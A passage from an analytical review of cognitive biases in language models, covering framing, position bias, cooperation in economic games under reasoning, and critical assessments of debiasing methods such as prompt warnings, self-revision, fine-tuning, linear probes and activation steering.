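Reasoning may help more with framing than with other biases. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3% across models. Kraishan reports that in these tests the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable advantage on the other biases.

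An example from Knipper and colleagues suggests why reasoning may reduce bias in some tasks but not others. A patient must choose between a surgeon whose patients die in 11% of cases and one with an 83% success rate. The second sounds better, but subtraction shows that the first has a success rate of 89%. A model that writes out this step will choose correctly. Many of the management decisions in Kraishan's items, by contrast, have no correct answer that can be calculated.

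The two studies also use different scores. Knipper and colleagues count an answer as biased only if it shifts in the same direction as human answers, so a model that overcorrects looks as resistant as one that ignores the framing. Kraishan points out that the same model could be classed as resistant on their measure but as reversing the framing effect on a signed measure, which records the direction of the shift.

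Microsoft's phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, showed a similar advantage. It avoided the biased answer to framing questions 82.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ. Across all eight biases, phi-4 did slightly better than QwQ-32B-Preview, at 73.6% compared with 71.4%.

Some of their other questions have no right answer. One is a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 on average, so they count choosing the sure 100 as biased. But someone who dislikes risk could do the same calculation and still take the sure 100 without contradicting themselves. A low score on such a question may reflect a preference that more reasoning would not change.

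### The order of the options

The order in which a prompt lists its options should not affect the answer, so order effects are errors even in matters of taste. Buchanan and Foster repeated some of their portfolio choices with a chain of thought. Position bias grew in all four models tested this way, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In Qwen 3, it also changed direction.

Reasoning models showed less bias on other tasks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports that when models answered questions about a collection of documents, the performance of reasoning models depended less on where the relevant document appeared. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examines where models put the correct option when they write multiple-choice questions. Reasoning versions spread the correct option slightly more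 evenly than their non-reasoning counterparts, but DeepSeek-Reasoner still strongly favoured some positions.

Part of the difference may be that finding a fact in a document has a checkable answer and choosing a portfolio does not. Order can still matter when there is a right answer, though. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original machine-learning experiment and a version with a planted flaw, and they often chose correctly when the two were shown in one order and wrongly when the order was reversed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could usually recognise the flaw, but whether it did depended on which version it read first.

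In terms of the two-factor formula, the order changed which reasoning the models were likely to write. It also changed the length of their reasoning and their stated confidence.

Stronger models may benefit more from long reasoning, as Claude Opus 5 did on Huang's yes-or-no questions. Those questions tested sensitivity to the form of a question, and a model could overcome that sensitivity but still be prone to anchoring.

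### Less cooperation after more reasoning

A model can also move away from typical human behaviour without making better decisions. Li and Shirado (2025) studied this with economic games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them all or put them all into a shared pool. The pool doubles and the players divide it equally. Each contribution of 100 points becomes 200, so the contributor gets back only 50 of them and the other three players get 50 each.

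GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When the researchers made it write 15 steps of reasoning first, the rate fell to 33%. They found lower cooperation with reasoning in all five model families they tested, both in this game and in a version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
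| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% |

The Claude and Qwen comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning because each tests the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning barely changed Claude's choices but eliminated cooperation in Qwen, so it does not lead every model to the same decision.

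The cooperative choice was always option A, so a preference for the first option could have inflated some of the rates measured without reasoning. That preference cannot explain all of them, because GPT-4o chose option A only 13% of the time in another game, where that option meant paying to punish a player who had given nothing.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group that always cooperates gains 4,000. Groups of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by keeping its own points while others contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less, and everyone's gains shrank.

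The reasoning was correct for a player who wants only the most points for itself in a single round, since that player should keep its points. But the prompts left open whether the game would continue. One of GPT-4o's five-step chains also ended with maximising self-interest, a goal that the payoffs do not justify. The same payoffs would favour contributing if the aim were the highest total for the group.

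Li and Shirado suggest that training on competitive tasks may have given reasoning models a zero-sum outlook. Their games cannot show this, because self-interest alone can explain the models' choices.

Models that cooperate less after reasoning could still be behaving as people do when they deliberate. In the 2012 experiment from which Li and Shirado took their title, people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than those who had time to reflect, although later studies had mixed results.

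Cooperation is not always desirable, either. Li and Shirado note that free riders exploit people who give unconditionally, and that malicious groups can cooperate to do harm. The reasoning that led o1 to keep its points would be welcome if it discouraged companies from fixing prices together, but not if it discouraged neighbours from sharing the cost of a flood wall they need.

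## What debiasing experiments have achieved

Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce bias, so researchers have tried other ways to remove it. They can add a warning to the prompt, have the model revise the prompt or its own answer, train the model further, or change its activations while it runs. Small changes to the prompt had already done little to reduce bias. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, which raised rational answers by only a few per cent, and asking models to restate the numbers in a prompt barely reduced anchoring.

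### Warnings in the prompt

*CogBias* tested warnings on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, using four kinds of question from existing datasets. For the judgement questions, from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the warning began "Think carefully and base your decision only on the objective facts". The other warnings were similar but adapted to each task.

| Type of question | What counts as success | Change with a warning (points) |
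|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Same answer as in the control version | −4.4 |
| Comparing two AI answers | Agreement with a reference ranking | −1.1 |
| Comparing two AI answers | Position independence | −0.9 |
| Social questions with too little information | Answering "cannot be determined" | +5.9 |
| Opinion surveys | Position independence | +40.5 |

Position independence is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the fraction of the time the model picks the first option. On the opinion surveys, the models picked it 78.1% of the time without a warning, which gives a score of 0.44. A gain of 40.5 points raises the score to about 0.84. The measure is imperfect, because a model choosing at random would pick the first option 36.8% of the time and score only 0.74.

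The warning may not account for all of this gain. In the paper's example, the prompt with the warning also lists the options in a different order. A model that tends to choose "get better" wherever it appears will pick the first option less often once another answer comes first, even if the warning has no effect. When the models compared two AI answers, a warning that the order was irrelevant had almost no effect. The warning for social questions included an instruction to answer "Unknown" if unsure, which was the correct answer to every question that counted towards the score.

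On judgement questions, the effect varied widely between biases:

| Bias | Matches the control answer, no warning | Matches the control answer, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| In-group bias | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% |

Anchoring was not among the five biases that improved most or the five that worsened most. The researchers suggest that warnings interfere with useful rules of thumb in financial questions. Another possible explanation is the scoring method. If the control answers came from prompts without the warning, any change caused by the warning would count against the model, even a sensible one. For example, a model might initially choose the smaller, sooner reward in both versions of a discounting question. If adding the warning to one version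 makes it choose the larger reward there, its answers no longer match and its accuracy falls, although the new choice is no less rational.

### Over-correction

A warning can also make a model look less biased without making it any less sensitive to the irrelevant element. Suppose the right answer to a budget question is always 40%. A high anchor raises a model's answer by 20 points and a low anchor lowers it by 20. A developer who has seen only high anchors adds an instruction to be cautious with large numbers, and this lowers every answer by 20 points:

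| Prompt | Answer without the instruction | Answer with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| High anchor | 60% | 40% |
| No anchor | 40% | 20% |
| Low anchor | 20% | 0% |

The instruction corrects the first answer, introduces an error into the second and increases the error in the third. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, the average error rises from 13.3 to 20 points. The gap between the high-anchor answer and the no-anchor answer is still 20 points, so a paired test that gives the instruction in both versions would show no change in bias. In a test that used only high anchors, the instruction would appear to eliminate the bias.

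### Having the model rewrite the prompt

A developer can have a model remove misleading information from a prompt instead of warning the model about it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe an iterative way to do this in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*. The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each contains a bias. If any does, the model names the type of bias, rewrites the prompt and checks it again. When it finds no more bias, it answers the rewritten prompt.

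They tested the method on questions about monetary policy, medicine and law, after adding a sentence that pointed to the wrong answer. One sentence claimed that 70% of all the questions had that answer, another that most people believed it, and a third that wrongly choosing the other option would bring severe punishment. The table gives accuracy on the monetary policy questions, averaged over prompts with each sentence alone and with all three together:

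| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.4% | 61.5% | 83.5% |
| Warning about bias | 54.9% | 72.0% | 86.6% |
| Examples of biased and unbiased answers | 36.2% | 24.5% | 71.0% |
| One rewrite of the prompt | 62.0% | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Repeated diagnosis and rewriting | 85.3% | 95.0% | 89.2% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy also rose from 26.9% to 77.6% in medicine and from 55.8% to 84.6% in law. Most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds helped mainly when a prompt contained all three sentences. With all three, GPT-3.5 answered 1.6% of the monetary policy questions correctly without help, 64.8% after one round of analysis and rewriting, and 84.8% with the full loop. GPT-4o did nearly as well with a single rewrite and no diagnosis as with the full method.

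These are large improvements, but the test makes them easy to achieve. The misleading part is a separate sentence, so the model only has to delete it. In an ordinary anchoring problem, the irrelevant number may be part of the information the model needs. The hints were also always wrong, so with two possible answers, a model that chose the opposite of what the hint suggested would have scored 100%, even though the hint still controlled its answer.

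Lyu and colleagues did not report accuracy on the same questions without any added sentence, so their results cannot show how close the method came to restoring normal performance. They also cannot show whether the method damages sound prompts, which it could do by deleting evidence. If 70% of the answers really were "B", a good judge would take this into account, and someone who faced severe punishment for wrongly choosing "A" might reasonably choose "B" when unsure.

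### Having the model revise its answer

A model can also be prompted to check its answer after giving it. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes a prompt for this, adapted from methods for debiasing people. It argues that a model does not examine its own knowledge unless that knowledge becomes part of its output, so users have to ask for this check.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, gave models a more detailed procedure for revision. They took five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice and turned each into three steps:

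- **Stereotype replacement:** recognise the stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, and replace it with a fairer interpretation.
- **Counter-stereotypical imaging:** recognise the stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it, and add concrete details about them.
- **Individuation:** look at the person instead of the group, gather facts about them, and adjust the judgement.
- **Perspective-taking:** adopt the person's point of view, imagine their experience, and use it in the response.
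- **Positive contact:** recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, and use it to question the stereotype.

They gave the models the exercises through prompt examples, further training, and guided revision, in which the model answers first and then applies one exercise to its answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B on five benchmarks and compared the results with those of 11 earlier debiasing methods. Guided revision alone and guided revision after further training took the top two average ranks for every model. At best, the models had an average bias of 2% and 90% accuracy on reasoning questions. Several earlier methods reduced bias as much but made the models much worse at reasoning.

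The five exercises worked about equally well. Positive contact was among the best, although a language model has no past meetings to recall and has to invent one. It is therefore doubtful that the exercises work in models for the same reasons as in people. They may work because the model reviews its answer with a reminder of what to look for. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models process social information differently or have become better at producing answers that score well.

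All five benchmarks concern stereotypes. One, for instance, tests whether a model systematically favours the stereotyped version of a sentence over another version. The experiments do not show whether a similar procedure would reduce anchoring or hyperbolic discounting, where there is no stereotype to recognise.

Less specific requests to revise an answer can do harm. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, asked four ordinary models to correct their answers for bias and measured the average score on six fairness tests and two reasoning tests:

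| Model | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 | 42.8 |

The averages include some gains. Llama's score on one test of stereotypes rose from 33.5 to 57.8, while its score on school mathematics fell from 81.8 to 67.2. Feng and colleagues attribute the losses partly to over-correction, in which models reject sound reasoning along with biased reasoning. *Debias It Yourself* also tested Llama 3.1 8B and used a few of the same benchmarks, but its instructions and most of its tests were different, so the contrast does not prove that a detailed procedure solves the problem. It does show that success on questions where moving away from a stereotype is always right does not necessarily extend to other questions.

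### Training a model to stop an error from spreading

Correcting a finished answer may come too late if the error began early in the reasoning. Each step in a chain of thought depends on the steps before it. Suppose a step is stereotyped 5% of the time when the previous step was sound and 80% of the time when the previous step was stereotyped. If p is the chance that one step is stereotyped, the chance for the next is

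0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.80 × p

The chance starts at 5% and rises to 8.8% at the second step and 15.3% at the fifth. If the steps were independent, it would stay at 5%.

Feng and colleagues tested for this effect by making models begin their reasoning with a biased sentence, such as one saying that a chief executive must be dominant and that the male candidate is therefore more suitable. Accuracy fell in all the models tested, by 11.6 points in one case. In 11.8–32.6% of cases, the models then wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", which suggested that they had detected a problem, but they still usually reached a biased conclusion.

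The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to recover. They first fine-tuned it on questions from BBQ, teaching it both to answer fairly and to repair biased answers. Next came a form of preference training that compared two continuations of the same reasoning, one biased and one corrected. The shared beginning did not affect the result, so training penalised only the part where the reasoning went wrong. To keep the model from improving only on easy examples, they also rewarded an even spread of progress, measured as

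J = (r₁ + … + r_B)² / (B × (r₁² + … + r_B²))

where r is the model's margin in favour of the corrected continuation and B is the number of examples. If four examples have margins of 1 each, J is 1. If one has a margin of 4 and the rest have none, J is 0.25. Finally, the model generated more training examples for itself, keeping only those where its repeated corrections settled on a stable answer.

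The average score on the eight tests rose from 77.5 to 81.7. Most of the improvement came from the initial fine-tuning, which had already raised the average to 80.6. Asking the model to correct itself had lowered the score by 13.5 points before training but raised it by 0.4 afterward. On the fairness tests not used in training, the score rose by 13.6 points on one based on credit data and by 2 to 4 points on three others, but fell by 0.3 on one based on online comments. The two reasoning scores did not fall.

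Training seems to have done more than remove stereotypes. On 1,000 BBQ questions without a planted sentence, the model's errors fell from 89 to 26. Stereotyped steps appeared in 29.2% of the errors before training and 23.1% after, which works out at 26 and 6 errors. Errors without such steps also fell, from 63 to 20, so the model became better at the test in general, as one would expect after training on thousands of similar questions.

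Further training achieved less in *Debias It Yourself*. Raj and colleagues used 500 examples of the exercises and 100 ordinary instructions, and training without revision brought only modest gains. Training a model only on examples about gender also reduced bias in other social categories, by up to 14.8%. This is better evidence of transfer than success on new questions about gender would be, but every category still involved stereotypes.

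Training on selected data can reduce or increase a bias, as Hu and colleagues showed by filtering partisan posts. Correcting one bias can also introduce other problems. For example, a penalty on long answers made a model more confident and less accurate.

### What a linear probe finds

Changing a model's activations avoids both retraining and extra instructions. The researchers first have to find a pattern in the network that corresponds to the bias. In *CogBias*, they looked for one in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with linear probes, as follows:

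1. They wrote pairs of prompts, one expected to encourage a bias and one expected to discourage it. Each of the four types of question had between 214 and 3,000 pairs.
2. They ran each prompt through the model and recorded its activations at the last token in each of the 80 layers. The activations in one layer form a long list of numbers, h.
3. For each layer, they fitted a weight to every number in the list so that σ(w · h), the logistic function of the weighted sum, gave the probability that h came from a bias-encouraging prompt.
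4. They tested the probe on the 20% of pairs that they had kept out of the fitting.

The first probes were more than 99% accurate, even in the earliest layers, where a model has hardly begun to process meaning. The researchers realised that the probes had learned to detect the debiasing instruction, which appeared in only one prompt of each pair.

The researchers redesigned the pairs so that both prompts contained guidance of the same form. For judgement questions, one prompt said that past examples are often reliable and rules of thumb usually work well, while the other said that past examples are unreliable and rules of thumb can cause systematic errors. The probes' average accuracy across the layers was still 99.8% for judgement questions and 93.9% for social questions, which had the lowest accuracy of the four types. The researchers concluded that the probes now detected the bias itself.

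This conclusion is doubtful, because the two prompts still differ in wording. A probe could separate them by detecting whether the guidance approves or disapproves of rules of thumb, even if this had no effect on the model's answers. The researchers had treated high accuracy in early layers as a warning sign. Accuracy averaged 99.8% over 80 layers, so no layer can have fallen below about 84%, and the early layers must still have separated the prompts well.

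The probes also failed to transfer between Llama and Qwen, with accuracy near 50%. This is weak evidence either way, because there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to store the same information in the same positions.

A better test would keep the guidance fixed and measure whether the probe can predict which questions the model will answer in a biased way. If it could, the probe would have found something related to the model's behaviour and not just to the text of the prompt.

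### Steering away from the bias

For steering, the researchers used a simpler direction than the probe's weights. They averaged the activations for the bias-encouraging prompts, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and scaled the result to length 1. While the model wrote its answer, they changed the activations in one layer at every token:

h′ = h − αv

Here v is the direction and α is the intervention's strength. Suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for bias-encouraging prompts and (1, 1) for the others. The direction is then (1, 0). With α = 2, steering moves the first average to (1, 1), as intended, but it also moves the second to (−1, 1). This kind of steering subtracts the same amount whether or not the model was about to make an error, so it can over-correct too.

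The researchers tried 31 strengths in each of three layers, with 100 test items per question type. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26–32% in both models. The effect was almost as large on question templates that the researchers had not used to find the direction, with a gap of at most 0.22 percentage points.

The comparison with random directions is much less favourable. The researchers generated 100 of them and steered with each at a strength of 1.5. The average changes in the bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, were:

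| Type of question | Llama, learned direction | Llama, random | Qwen, learned direction | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and in three cases the random directions worked slightly better. Directions at right angles to the learned one did about as well. A direction learned from one type of question reduced bias on the other types almost as much as on its own. This would be expected if any disturbance of the network lowers the score, so it is not clear evidence that the debiasing transfers to untested biases.

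Disturbing a model can lower its bias score by making its answers erratic or unusable. A model that always picks the first of two options shows order bias on every question. If it chose at random, it would pick the first option in both orders only a quarter of the time. In an early round of tests, strong steering reduced the bias score to zero for every type of question, but accuracy on ten simple questions, such as naming the capital of France, also fell to zero at a steering strength of 1.

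The researchers later measured the effect on other abilities with 25 benchmarks, but mostly at weaker settings than those that produced the main result:

| Model and type of question | Strength for the 26–32% reduction | Strength on the 25 benchmarks | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | −19.0 |
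| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

At a strength of 0.1, Llama kept its abilities, but its bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The benchmarks do not show what happens to Llama's abilities at the strengths that reduced bias by a quarter or more. Qwen's average loss of 19 points includes a fall of 50.5 points on a test of medical knowledge, so in any medical use the debiasing would do far more harm than the bias.

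### What a convincing test needs

A debiasing experiment has to show whether a model judges better or has merely changed its answers. It should test the model on unseen items that differ in more than wording from those used to develop the method. For instance, researchers could develop a method on anchoring and framing, then test it on hyperbolic discounting without changing its instructions or settings. Success would suggest that the model had learned something general about irrelevant information.

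Debiasing results should show the direction of bias as well as its size. *Debias It Yourself* measures the distance from the unbiased value, so choosing the stereotyped sentence 60% of the time and choosing it 40% of the time both count as a bias of 10 points. This rightly treats over-correction as an error, but it hides whether the model favors or avoids the stereotype. A signed average shows direction but can hide the size of the bias, because scores of +0.3 on half the items and −0.3 on the other half average to zero. Reporting how many items fall on each side of the unbiased value, and by how much, avoids both problems.

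Debiasing experiments need control cases without the bias, to check whether the intervention damages answers that were already sound. Many stories in BBQ, for example, come in two versions, one without enough information to answer the question and one with it. A model that has learned always to say "cannot be determined" would do perfectly on the first version and fail the second. Controls for anchoring should include numbers from reliable sources, which a good judge would use. The intervention also needs a control, such as a neutral instruction of the same length or steering in a random direction.

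The capability check should use the same model and settings as the bias test, and count refusals and unreadable answers as failures. It should also cover a broad set of tasks, because an average can hide a severe loss on one of them.
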